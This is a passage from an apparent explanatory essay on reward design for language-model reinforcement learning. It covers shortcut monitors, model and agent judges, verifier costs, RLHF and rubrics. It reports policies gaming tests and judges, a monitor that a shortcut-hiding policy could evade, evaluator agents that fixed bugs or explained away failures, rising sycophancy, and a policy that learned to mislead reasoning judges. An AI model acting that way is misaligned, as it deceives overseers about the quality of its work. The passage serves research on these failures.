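|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 68.8% | 61.1% |
| Passed, with a shortcut flagged | 28.6% | 0.6% |
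| Passed, with no shortcut flagged | 40.2% | 60.5% |

The unmonitored policy scored almost eight points higher on the tests alone, but about 20 points lower when flagged passes counted as failures. The monitor that flagged these passes also supplied the training penalties, so a policy that had learned to hide its shortcuts would also go unflagged. Some flagged rollouts may also have contained a real fix.

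Web pages need to look right and respond properly, so the team first tried a model judge that scored source code and screenshots against a checklist. Policies learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer code. The team then switched to a judge that was given a recording of a program clicking, scrolling and filling in forms on the page. Output length stayed stable and test scores were higher. Using this judge to select training examples also raised a model's result from 78 to 84 in a human evaluation.

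The third source of reward was users' reactions. A language model labelled 535,737 rounds of conversation between Alibaba's engineers and a coding assistant. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of the engineers' messages were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive, because satisfied users tend to move straight on to the next request. Dropping the responses that users disliked lowered the average score on three coding benchmarks from 41.8% to 37.2%, because even those responses contained useful material. Pushing the policy away from disliked responses and towards liked ones worked better, raising the score on SWE-bench Verified from 54.2% to 59.8%.

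For whole software projects written from a description, the evaluator was an agent. Early versions often read the code without running it, and they missed projects that could not start. Some fixed the bugs before grading, or explained away failed tests. More detailed instructions raised the evaluator's success at picking the best of up to four projects from 57.9% to 67.4% over four versions, but it fell to 59.6% when the team added still more rules. A model fine-tuned on about 9,000 examples that the evaluator had approved scored 23.5, compared with 21.6 for a model fine-tuned on the same number chosen at random. But training for longer on all 19,050 examples, without using the evaluator to select them, gave 24.8.

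### Does every fixed verifier lose its value?

The Qwen Team draws a broader conclusion from these experiments than its evidence supports. It concludes that "no fixed reward function can remain effective as policy capability continues to grow", so developers must keep improving the verifier along with the policy.

The clearest support is the unmonitored run on bug fixes. Late in training, the share of clean passes fell sharply while the pass rate on the tests could stay high. The growing web-page code is a second, milder case. The other two designs selected or weighted data collected in advance, so no policy was optimising against those verifiers as it improved. The team updated its monitor's list of shortcuts between stages of training but reports no run with a frozen list, so the original list might have done nearly as well. The interactive web-page judge did not visibly fail in the reported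 training.

The theory is also too weak to support the claim. The team cites Skalse and colleagues as showing that reward hacking is inevitable, but the theorem in that work does not establish this for any particular training run. The team also cites Rice's theorem, that no program can correctly answer a non-trivial question about behaviour for every possible program. A fixed checker can still judge many particular programs correctly.

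A fixed reward can remain useful as a policy improves. Go's scoring rule stayed the same while programs went from weak amateurs to better than any human. AlphaZero played against itself, so its opponent improved as it did, which kept winning difficult and the results informative. Similarly, when a policy passes every test, a developer can often restore the training signal by using harder tasks with the same checker. A fixed reward loses its value when the policy becomes able to exploit errors in it, which is probably common in software engineering but doesn't happen with every reward.

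A developer may not notice when this happens. If 80 of 100 rollouts pass, the training records could look the same whether all 80 are correct or 30 exploit a gap in the tests. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show that the information available during training is, in general, not enough to detect such errors, or to guarantee reducing them without also losing correct answers. They propose auditing some rollouts for correctness and using the results to adjust the update. In their experiments, which included a language model, partial auditing reduced the accepted errors and increased the share of correct responses.

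### Differences of kind and of degree

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, describes answer checkers, test suites and model judges with the same two error rates. Simple and complex rewards therefore differ only in degree for the policy gradient. A wrong entry in an answer key and a model judge's bias toward long essays both reinforce bad outputs. Which does more harm depends on how often each error occurs and how easily the policy can exploit it.

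Measurable rewards and human-value rewards differ fundamentally in how people can establish that a score is wrong. If a checker treats 10,001 as equal to 10,000, anyone can confirm the mistake, and one repair to the checker corrects every later score. If a judge gives a poem 0.8 and a reader thinks it deserves 0.6, only further human judgement can settle the disagreement, and it may fail to. In some tasks, such as winning at Go or proving a theorem already stated in a formal language, the score defines the goal, so a correctly written checker leaves no gap between the two to exploit.

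Most software work falls between these cases. A test gives a definite result, but deciding whether the test is fair takes judgement, and OpenAI's engineers and its AI-assisted review reached different conclusions about dozens of tasks. When developers use a simple proxy for a complex goal, people therefore use their judgement to design and audit the verifier instead of to assess each rollout. This is far less work than judging millions of rollouts, but developers may have to repeat it whenever a stronger policy finds a new gap in the verifier.

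## What a complex reward costs to evaluate, in money and time

A simple formula shows how much evaluation adds to the cost of training. For a run with $N$ rollouts, the total cost is roughly

$$C = N(g + e) + F$$

Here $g$ is the cost of generating one rollout and updating the policy with it, and $e$ is the cost of evaluating that rollout. $F$ is the fixed cost of building the tasks and anything the verifier needs, such as tests or a *rubric* (a weighted list of criteria that a judge marks as met or unmet). Simple rewards have a tiny $e$, but their $F$ can be large because someone has to write the tests.

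### From an answer match to a human expert

In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner and colleagues trained language models on medical questions. A run had about 96,000 rollouts (100 steps, 120 questions per step and 8 rollouts per question). Training their largest policy took about 24 hours of H100 time (the H100 is a high-end Nvidia chip), or $60 at an assumed $2.50 an hour. The table adds the cost of evaluation by four kinds of verifier. The last row assumes a person spends five minutes on each rollout and earns $60 an hour.

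| Verifier | Evaluation, per rollout | Evaluation, whole run | Evaluation as a share of $N(g + e)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer match | Almost nothing | Under $1 | About 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B, a small open-weight model | $0.00045 | $43 | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, a large commercial model | $0.133 | $12,787 | 99.5% |
| Human expert | $5 | $480,000 | 99.99% |

When the reward is an answer match, nearly all the running cost comes from generating outputs and updating the model. If Opus 4.6 judges the outputs instead, evaluation costs over 200 times as much as the rest of the run, and if people judge them, it costs 8,000 times as much.

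Five minutes is also optimistic for professional work. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experts compared pieces of work from 44 occupations, and each comparison took over an hour on average. Teachers who graded research proposals for *Exposía* (2026), a dataset on academic writing, typically needed one to two hours per proposal. At an hour per rollout, the cost in the human row would rise to $5.76 million.

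When the policy is an agent that works for a long time, even an expensive model judge can be a minor part of the cost, while expert evaluation still dominates it. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, expected rollouts to reach 500,000 tokens within a year, at $15 per million tokens, so generating one would cost $7.50. A judge that read the whole rollout once would add $2.50, at the $5 per million tokens implied by Plesner's figures for Opus 4.6. An expert who spent an hour on it would add $60.

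### Cheap judges in medicine, law and finance

The price difference between Gemma and Opus helps a developer only if the cheaper judge trains a policy about as well. Plesner and colleagues tested a range of judges on rubric-based tasks in medicine, law and finance. They used GRPO to train Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on the medical tasks, and only the 8-billion-parameter model on the law and finance tasks.

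They screened 52 models as judges and chose 12 for training, including open-weight models such as Gemma 4 and commercial ones such as Grok 4.20. Three costlier models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, scored the finished policies as reference judges.

Gemma 4 26B had the best average result across all three fields. Policies trained with it scored an average of 1.0 point out of 100 below those trained with the best judge in each setting, and grading cost an estimated 98.8% less than with the reference judges. A second rule picked the cheapest judge that matched a reference judge's verdicts at least 80% of the time, or the cheapest overall if none did. Policies trained with the judges it picked scored 2.7 points below the best on average, and grading cost 99.7% less. But on the mixed set of medical tasks the gap was 6.2 points, and the policy improved only 46% as much as the one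 trained with the best judge.

Some judges made the policy worse. The table shows scores on the hard medical tasks, along with F1, which measures how well a judge's verdicts agree with the reference judges' (1 is perfect agreement).

| Training judge | F1 | Score of the 8-billion policy | Score of the 1.7-billion policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 16 | 8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 34 | 26 |
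| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 34 | 27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 8 | 6 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 21 | 3 |

With LFM2 24B as judge, the smallest policy's answers shrank from an average of 808 tokens to about one. Qwen3 8B had the same F1 as Gemma 4 26B, yet every policy trained with it scored lower than when it started, and Plesner and colleagues could not determine why. They chose Gemma 4 26B after seeing the training results, and a developer in a new field might have to pay for several trial runs to find a judge that works as well.

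The largest gap in the evidence is that the study trained no policy with a reference judge, because the grading would have cost too much. It therefore can't show whether spending $12,787 on Opus 4.6 would have produced a better model than spending $43 on Gemma. The reference judges are also language models and may share biases with the cheaper ones. All three agreed on 81.5% of criteria in one sample. Two people checked 50 of Opus's verdicts and found no mistakes, which is reassuring, but 50 is a very small sample.

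Answer length may also have distorted some results. In the legal and finance runs, average answers grew from around 2,000 tokens to nearly the 5,000-token limit, and Plesner and colleagues did not test whether the added text was useful or merely pleased the judges. They ran no controlled repeats, so small differences between judges could be due to chance. All four researchers are affiliated with Handshake AI, a company that sells training data.

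The savings depend heavily on what providers charge. Opus used 3.9 times as many tokens as Gemma 4 26B but cost 296 times as much. The Gemma figure is based on a list price because the provider did not report a price. A developer can avoid that uncertainty by running Gemma on its own chips, where grading all 96,000 rollouts would take about 14 H100-hours, or $35 at the rate assumed above.

### What tasks, rubrics and labels cost

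When judging is this cheap, writing the rubrics can cost far more than applying them. For *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), 20 clinicians spent 919 hours writing 3,108 rubrics. That is 17.7 minutes per rubric, or $29.50 at $100 an hour. If clinicians wrote one rubric at this rate for each of the 3,600 medical questions in Plesner's training set, $F$ would be about $106,000. Later runs could reuse the rubrics at no extra cost.

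A language model wrote rubrics for the same clinical project at two cents each, and in later experiments these rubrics ranked AI systems about as consistently as the clinicians' rubrics did. Training is a harder test than ranking finished systems, though, because a policy in training can learn to exploit gaps in the rubric. For code, *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) found that judging 15 submissions cost about a third as much as having an agent write the task's rubric. The total cost of judging would exceed the cost of writing the rubric at around 50 submissions, which a training run could easily reach on a single task.

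The rubrics in *PPT-Eval* (2026), a test of agents that edit presentations, took about 150 hours of human work even though they started from model-written drafts. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) needed at least 1,000 hours for 130 web-search tasks and the scripts that judge them, or nearly eight hours per task.

Simpler data can be very cheap. *OpenCUA* (2025) reports paying about $20,000 for people to record themselves doing 22,000 computer tasks, less than a dollar per task. *AgentSynth* (2025) estimates that building one task for OSWorld, a test of computer use, took 4.4 hours, which could cost from $9 to $110 depending on wages in the country. Its own system generated synthetic examples for about $0.60 each.

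Commercial training tasks cost much more. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI in 2026, gathered information from 18 people at AI developers and at companies that build *environments*, the software in which an agent acts and a grader scores it. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, though rare ones cost $20,000. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much. SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, reports that a copy of a website costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said a high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack costs around $300,000.

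Many of these tasks have simple rewards, such as whether the tests pass or whether a figure in a spreadsheet is right, so most of the human work falls under $F$. This work recurs because a better policy needs new tasks. Interviewees wanted tasks that a model solves at least 2–3% of the time, and one suggested discarding a task once the success rate reaches about 70%. Interviewees described quality control as the main obstacle to making more tasks, partly because stopping a policy from gaming the grader takes many rounds of checking.

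Researchers disagree about whether this human work costs more than the computation. Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, give the example of SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries. Training it took $360 of computation, while its 600 labelled examples would have cost $60,000 at an assumed $100 each. Erdil and colleagues estimate that a single long agent task uses $480 of computation per run, or $2,400 over five runs, and conclude that developers should spend thousands of dollars on each task.

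Both estimates call for caution. Zhu and Kang's $100 is a guess, and their industry-wide figure, that labelling cost 3.1 times as much as computation in 2024, counts only final training runs. Erdil and colleagues work at Mechanize, which sells environments. They cite DeepSeek-R1 for their assumption of 64 rollouts per task, but DeepSeek-AI reports 16 per question for R1-Zero, which would cut the cost to $120 per run. In a discussion on Redwood Research's blog, one estimate of the computation for a hard software task was $10 to $1,000, and a reader thought that was too low by a factor of ten or a hundred.

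Rollout length explains much of the disagreement. A short database query costs almost nothing to generate, so labels account for most of the cost, while hours of agent work can cost more than creating the task. At the largest developers, computation is probably still the largest cost overall. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, and a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computation for research and development in 2026.

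### When the score arrives late

Paying for more people or chips can shorten some delays, including the time spent scoring rollouts. In Plesner's medical runs, each training step requires 960 scores. Twenty people working at five minutes per rollout would take four hours per step, or 50 eight-hour days for 100 steps. Gemma 4 26B could grade a step in about eight minutes on one chip.

Money can't shorten the wait for a late outcome, and that wait recurs with every update. If a reward depends on how a customer feels a month later, 100 sequential updates take more than eight years. A trainer can keep updating on old rollouts while waiting, but those rollouts came from an earlier policy and become less useful as the policy changes. The usual alternative is to reward an early sign of success, such as a customer's immediate rating. This removes the delay, but the early sign is a proxy that can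 be over-optimised.

### Finding the decision that mattered

Long tasks also make it harder to learn from a score after it arrives. Suppose a task has $H$ independent decisions. In each, the policy picks at random between a good option that adds one point to the final score and a bad one that adds nothing, and the trainer sees only the total. To find out whether one decision matters, the trainer can compare the average totals of rollouts that took each option. The true difference is one point, but the other decisions add noise. With $n$ rollouts split evenly, the standard error of the comparison is

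$$\sqrt{\frac{H - 1}{n}}$$

Reducing it to half a point takes $4(H - 1)$ rollouts, which is 36 for ten decisions and 3,996 for a thousand. The same rollouts can inform every decision, so the trainer doesn't need a separate set for each one. But a rollout with a hundred times as many decisions also costs about a hundred times as much to generate, so the total cost in this example rises roughly ten-thousand-fold.

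Scoring each decision separately would remove most of this noise. A program may be able to do that cheaply for a game or a proof, but for a research project someone has to judge whether an early choice of method was sensible. That judgment raises $e$ and may be harder to make than a judgment of the final result. Intermediate rewards can also mislead, as they did when the boat in CoastRunners circled for points.

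### Tasks that a policy cannot practise

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel groups several of these problems under the term "grindability" in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026). A task is grindable if a developer can run many attempts in parallel in a simulator that behaves the same way each time and can restart from the same point. Patel argues that this matters as much as verifiability. Wei's law includes fast, parallel checking, but a task can be quick to check and still be slow or impossible to attempt a thousand times.

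Patel's main example is computer use, where he thinks progress has been much slower than in coding, even though it is easy to check whether an agent has ordered the right item from a shop. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a software project but can't send them all through Amazon's checkout, because Amazon would detect and block them. Barber and Denain report that Amazon has blocked most AI agents and sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping tool.

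Copies of websites avoid this problem, but they cost money. Nobody can copy an election or a court case this way, or rerun it with one decision changed to see what difference that made. This is a practical problem for GRPO, which needs several attempts at the same task. An algorithm with a learned baseline can use one attempt per task, but it still needs many attempts overall, and conditions may change between them.

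The evidence from computer use is weak. Patel gives no measurements of its progress and acknowledges other possible causes. Models see much less visual data than text in early training, and an hour of video takes about a million tokens. He also expects computer use to improve greatly once AI can build accurate copies of applications.

That may already be happening. *The Training Grounds* (2026), a survey of environments, cites an average cost of about $4 per environment for AutoEnv, which uses language models to write the code. A collection listed in Hugging Face's *Environments* has 1,000 synthetic environments with 10,000 tasks. But low prices don't guarantee quality. A researcher at an AI developer told Barber and Denain that many website copies are too buggy to be useful.

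A policy can also learn from the real world without resets if it gets quick results from enough similar attempts. Patel mentions Cursor's code-completion model, which handles over 400 million requests a day and learns from which suggested edits programmers accept. He takes this as a sign of how much data current methods need. The example also shows that many attempts and fast feedback can substitute for a simulator, though few tasks outside popular software offer so much of both.

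Developers may not need to train models on every task directly. Many hope that training on a wide range of grindable tasks will produce skills that carry over to the rest, though Patel treats this as an open question. The evidence so far is mixed. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Chetan Rane of Scale AI says that some generalisation happens "but there are fundamental limitations". Scale AI sells training data and environments, and it would sell less of both if skills carried over easily.

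Patel's preferred solution is to learn more from each real attempt. In on-policy self-distillation, a copy of the model with a whole work session in its context acts as the teacher, and the trainer moves the original model's token-by-token predictions towards the teacher's. This gives a training signal for every token without an external score. It works only if having the session in context improves the teacher's predictions, which is hard to check before the outcome of the work is known.

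Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) raises a more ambitious objection. Learning algorithms transfer well to new tasks even though trained models often don't; the same algorithm, for example, mastered both chess and Go. AI systems doing research inside a data centre might therefore invent an algorithm that learns real jobs from as few examples as a person needs, and developers could collect those examples within months. This depends on AI first becoming far better than people at AI research, and Forethought accepts that shortages of data would slow progress towards that point. Some delay would also remain with a more efficient algorithm, because a system that needs only ten court cases to learn from can follow them all at once but still has to wait for the verdicts.

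## Learning a reward from human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) collects a limited number of human comparisons and uses them to train a reward model, which then scores the rollouts. This makes human judgement affordable because, in the cost formula $C = N(g + e) + F$, it moves human work from $e$, the cost of evaluating each rollout, to the fixed cost $F$.

### From a choice to a number

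OpenAI used this method to turn its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers for the model to imitate. The remaining steps were:

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt.
2. A contractor ranks the answers from best to worst.
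3. The developer trains a reward model to predict these rankings.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to write answers that the reward model scores highly, with a KL penalty.
5. Contractors rank answers from the new policy, and the developer repeats steps 3 and 4.

Raters compare answers because people find it hard to give consistent marks. One rater's 7 may be another's 5, even if they agree on which answer is better. But the policy gradient needs a number for each answer. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, connects the two. If answers A and B have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

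$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The predicted share of people who prefer A depends only on the difference between the two rewards. It is 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% when A's reward is higher by 1, and 88% when it is higher by 2. Chess ratings are similar, in that the difference between two players' ratings is used to predict the result.

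To fit the reward model, the trainer minimises the average of this loss over all comparisons, where $r_w$ is the reward of the answer that the rater preferred and $r_l$ is the reward of the other:

$$L = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_w - r_l)}}$$

The loss is 0.31 if the model scores the preferred answer one point higher than the other and 1.31 if it scores it one point lower. Each label pushes the chosen answer's reward up relative to the other's, with a strength equal to the probability the model gave to the opposite choice. Suppose 73% of raters choose answer A over answer B. When A's reward is one point higher, 73% of labels push the difference up with a strength of 0.27, and 27% push it down with a strength of 0.73. These pushes cancel out, so the model settles at a difference of one point. The difference therefore reflects the share of raters who prefer A, even though each label records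 only one choice.

The formula places every answer on a single scale, so it can't represent a group in which most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

### What the penalty does to a slight preference

In step 4, the trainer maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty. The best possible policy under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. A smaller $\beta$ therefore magnifies differences in reward.

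The table shows this for a prompt with two possible answers, which the starting policy gives equally often. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used a $\beta$ of 0.05 for most of its training runs.

| Raters who prefer A | Reward difference | A's share with β = 1 | With β = 0.2 | With β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 55% | 73% | 98.2% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 88% | 99.97% |
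| 73% | 1.00 | 73% | 99.3% | Over 99.99% |

In practice, training usually stops well short of this optimum, but it still moves the policy towards it. With a weak penalty, a slight preference among raters can lead the policy to produce the preferred kind of response nearly every time.

### Human comparisons against the true score

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, ran the first large direct test of the gap between simple and learned rewards. They took tasks that already had a score, hid the score from the policy and trained the policy on comparisons instead, so that they could measure the result with the true score.

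The tasks were eight simulated robotics problems and seven Atari games. Contractors read a description of one or two sentences, then watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the better clip in each pair. Each choice usually took three to five seconds. The reward model scored each moment, and a clip's reward was the sum of those scores, so the model could learn to score individual moments from comparisons of whole clips. Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters choose at random 10% of the time, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the difference is obvious.

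Some runs used synthetic labels from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true score. Because these labels contain no human error, the runs show how much performance the agent loses by learning from comparisons instead of from the true score itself.

| Task | Labels | Result compared with training on the true score |
|---|---|---|
| Eight robotics tasks | 700 | Nearly matched it |
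| Eight robotics tasks | 1,400 synthetic | Slightly better |
| BeamRider and Pong | 3,300 synthetic | Matched it or came close |
| Seaquest and Qbert | Synthetic | Eventually came close, but learned more slowly |
| Space Invaders and Breakout | Synthetic | Improved substantially but never matched it |
| Qbert | 5,500 human | Did not get past the first level |
| Enduro | 5,500 human | Better |

On most Atari games, human labels worked about as well as, or slightly worse than, the same number of synthetic labels. The human results are less certain because each comes from a single run, while the others are averages of three or five runs.

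Training on the learned reward sometimes worked better than training on the true score because the learned reward gave the policy more guidance along the way, another example of reward shaping. In the driving game Enduro, a policy that acts at random rarely overtakes another car, so it rarely scores. Raters favoured any progress towards overtaking, which gave the policy something to learn from much earlier. A different algorithm trained on the true score did about as well as the human-trained policy.

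The method also worked for behaviours with no ready-made score. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time.

Collecting new comparisons during training was important. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all the labels for Pong at the start, the reward model learned only part of the game from the early clips. The policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played extremely long rallies.

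### Why this was affordable

Learning an Atari game took thousands of hours of play. At about $7.25 an hour, the US minimum wage, paying someone to watch a thousand hours would cost $7,250. Christiano and colleagues instead had people judge less than 1% of what the policy did and used a reward model to score everything. They estimated that 5,000 comparisons took five hours and cost about $36, while the computation for a run cost about $25. Since labels and computation already cost about the same, they saw little to gain from reducing the number of labels further.

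For InstructGPT, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Ranking four answers produces six comparisons and ranking nine produces 36, so the dataset's 33,000 prompts yielded between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. Comparisons from the same ranking overlap heavily, so they carry less information than the same number of separate judgements.

Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to the original GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons. They even preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Part of this improvement came from training on the example answers, but the models trained with reinforcement learning also did better than those trained only on examples.

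The savings depend on the reward model being right about outputs that nobody has judged.

### How often people agree

Ouyang and colleagues report that the contractors who produced InstructGPT's training labels agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen at random. A separate group agreed on 77.3%, and researchers in earlier work on summaries agreed with one another 73% of the time.

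These rates limit how accurate any reward model can be, since it can do no better than predict the majority's choice. If every pair of answers divides raters equally strongly, 72.6% agreement means that about 84% of raters side with the majority, so a perfect reward model would predict 84% of individual choices. If raters are instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the limit is only 72.6%. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted 72.4% of the preferences of contractors whose labels they were trained on. The agreement rate doesn't show how disagreement is spread across pairs, so these models may have been almost at the limit or about 11 points below it.

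Individual raters are also inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looks at cases where one person rated answers to two similar prompts. In PRISM, a dataset with participants from 75 countries, the typical rater gave scores at least 15 points apart in more than half of these cases. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, the figure was about a third. Some of these differences may be justified because the prompts were not identical.

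The usual dataset contains only the prompts, the answers and the raters' choices, according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026). A developer with only this data can't easily tell whether choices differ because of a mistake, a change of mood or a real difference in taste.

### Length and flattery

Raters also share biases, which don't average out the way random errors do. For example, longer answers tend to look more helpful to them. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its scores largely by writing longer answers. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, answer length stayed much more stable.

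Developers can correct for length because it is easy to measure, but flattery is harder to detect. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues analysed preference data from the AI company Anthropic and found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. Training against preference models sometimes made answers more agreeable and less truthful. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering.

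Even a small bias could have this effect. If 55% of raters prefer the flattering version of an otherwise equal answer, the ideal policy in the table above flatters 98% of the time when $\beta$ is 0.05. What happens in practice is less clear. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that earlier studies often didn't establish whether the learned reward, the training algorithm or both had made flattery more common.

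### What raters cannot see

A comparison is only informative if the rater can tell which output is better. In Qbert, a policy trained on synthetic labels eventually came close to the performance of one trained on the true score, but a policy trained on human labels did not get past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suspect that the short clips were confusing and hard to judge. The program that produced the synthetic labels didn't have this problem because it could read the score.

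The robotics tasks posed a similar difficulty because their original scores included a penalty for using too much turning force in the joints, which nobody can see in a video. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty. That was reasonable for a benchmark, but developers can't leave out a quality they care about, such as the correctness of a medical answer, just because raters can't see it. Non-experts may prefer a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy right one, and a reward model trained on their choices will learn to score the fluent answer higher. Expert raters help, but they cost more and their knowledge has limits. One proposed remedy, recursive reward modelling, uses trained models to help people evaluate.

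### One score for many people

Even careful experts can prefer different answers, and training can produce a policy that almost never gives the answer the minority prefers. If 60% of raters prefer a detailed answer to a short one, the ideal policy in the table above, with a $\beta$ of 0.05, writes the short version about three times in 10,000.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they aligned InstructGPT to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers, not to human values in general. They found that contractors who had produced no training labels liked the model about as much as those who had. But both groups came from the same vendors, so this is weak evidence of what the wider public would prefer. The contractors also had to guess what the customers who wrote the prompts wanted.

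*Judging with Confidence* (2025) proposes training judges to predict how opinions divide rather than give a single verdict, which preserves information that a majority label discards. But as *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out, a method can consider diverse views and still reduce several acceptable answers to one target. Even with more accurate predictions, developers still have to decide whether the policy should follow the majority, adapt to each user or avoid what any group strongly dislikes.

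### Reward models that reason before scoring

A standard reward model reads a response and outputs a number directly. Newer ones first write out their reasoning, which lets them check facts or work through a calculation. There are several ways to turn this assessment into a reward. *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) uses the probability that the model answers "Yes" when asked whether the response is good. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) instead passes the reasoning to a second model that outputs the score.

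In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasoning makes a reward model better for training. They used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard in place of people. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its scores, some with reasoning and some without, and then trained policies using the Qwen3 models' scores as the reward.

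Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge eventually over-optimised, and its gold-standard score fell. Larger judges delayed the decline but did not prevent it, and neither did a KL penalty. With reasoning judges, the gold-standard score kept rising. The judges' agreement with the gold standard did not predict this difference. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, a non-reasoning judge with 14 billion parameters scored 87.8 and a reasoning judge with 4 billion scored 85.9, yet only the policy trained with the smaller judge scored highly on the gold standard.

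Liu and colleagues read the outputs of the policy trained with that smaller judge and found that it had learned to mislead judges instead of doing what users asked. The same tactic worked on another model, GPT-4.1, which chose the policy's creative writing over Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. The reasoning judges had not solved over-optimisation. The policy had exploited a weakness that the gold standard shared, so the gold score never fell, as it usually does when a policy over-optimises.

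One possible reason is that the successful judges learned from the gold standard's reasoning and so may have inherited its blind spots. Reasoning judges trained without that reasoning led to ordinary over-optimisation. The experiment doesn't show how reasoning judges would compare if people supplied the labels and assessed the results.

Reasoning also increases the compute needed for each score. The best judges generated almost 1,000 tokens per verdict, and judges that generated only 43 allowed more severe over-optimisation. Liu and colleagues used as many machines to run the reasoning judges as to train the policy.

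### Do better benchmark scores lead to better policies?

Developers want to identify a good reward model without paying for a full training run. RewardBench 2 tests whether a reward model can pick the best of four answers on subjects including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 (where 1 is perfect) between a model's benchmark score and how well it selected the best of 16 answers in other tests.

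The benchmark was much less informative about reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models. Low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results, but among suitable reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5, the policies were about equally good. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly helped because they came from a different base model than the policy or were trained on different kinds of prompts. Selecting from 16 answers doesn't change the policy, while reinforcement learning moves it towards outputs that the benchmark may not cover. Reward variance, which accuracy doesn't measure, also affects how fast a policy learns.

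*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares three benchmarks' rankings of reward models with the rankings of the policies trained on those models with reinforcement learning. The highest rank correlation was only 0.37, for the paper's own benchmark.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) offers a possible explanation. It compares two reasoning reward models with nearly identical accuracy on three benchmarks. A policy trained with the first kept improving, while a policy trained with the second collapsed. The second reward model more often reached the right verdict for a bad reason. In one illustration, a user is upset about a failed presentation, and a reward model correctly prefers the kinder reply, but only because that reply has bullet points. A benchmark would count this verdict as correct, but a policy trained on such verdicts could learn to use bullet points rather than to be kind.

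Lai and colleagues therefore counted a verdict as correct only if its reasoning also matched a reference explanation. This stricter score had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96 with the quality of the trained policies, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy. They also trained reward models to meet the stricter standard. The larger of these raised the policy's average score on eight benchmarks from 53.9 to 61.7. A reward model of the same size trained only to give correct verdicts raised it to 59.4.

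The correlations come from only a few reward models, several of which Lai and colleagues had trained to do well on their own measure. On one benchmark, all the accuracies fell between about 73% and 76%, so they varied too little to predict much. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote the reference explanations and judged whether the reasoning matched them. For now, a developer can use a benchmark to rule out weak reward models, but still has to train a policy with a promising one and have people read the outputs to find out whether it works.

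## Scoring open-ended work with rubrics and model judges

A developer can't easily tell from a reward model's score whether an answer scored well for its kindness or for its bullet points. A rubric makes the reasons explicit by listing weighted criteria, which a model judge marks as met or unmet. This still takes judgement, but the questions are narrower. "Does this answer mention fluid resuscitation?" leaves much less room for disagreement than "Is this good medical advice?"

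### From a checklist to a number

HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations, has criteria that physicians wrote separately for each conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. With $w_j$ as the points for criterion $j$, and $z_j$ as 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not, the score is

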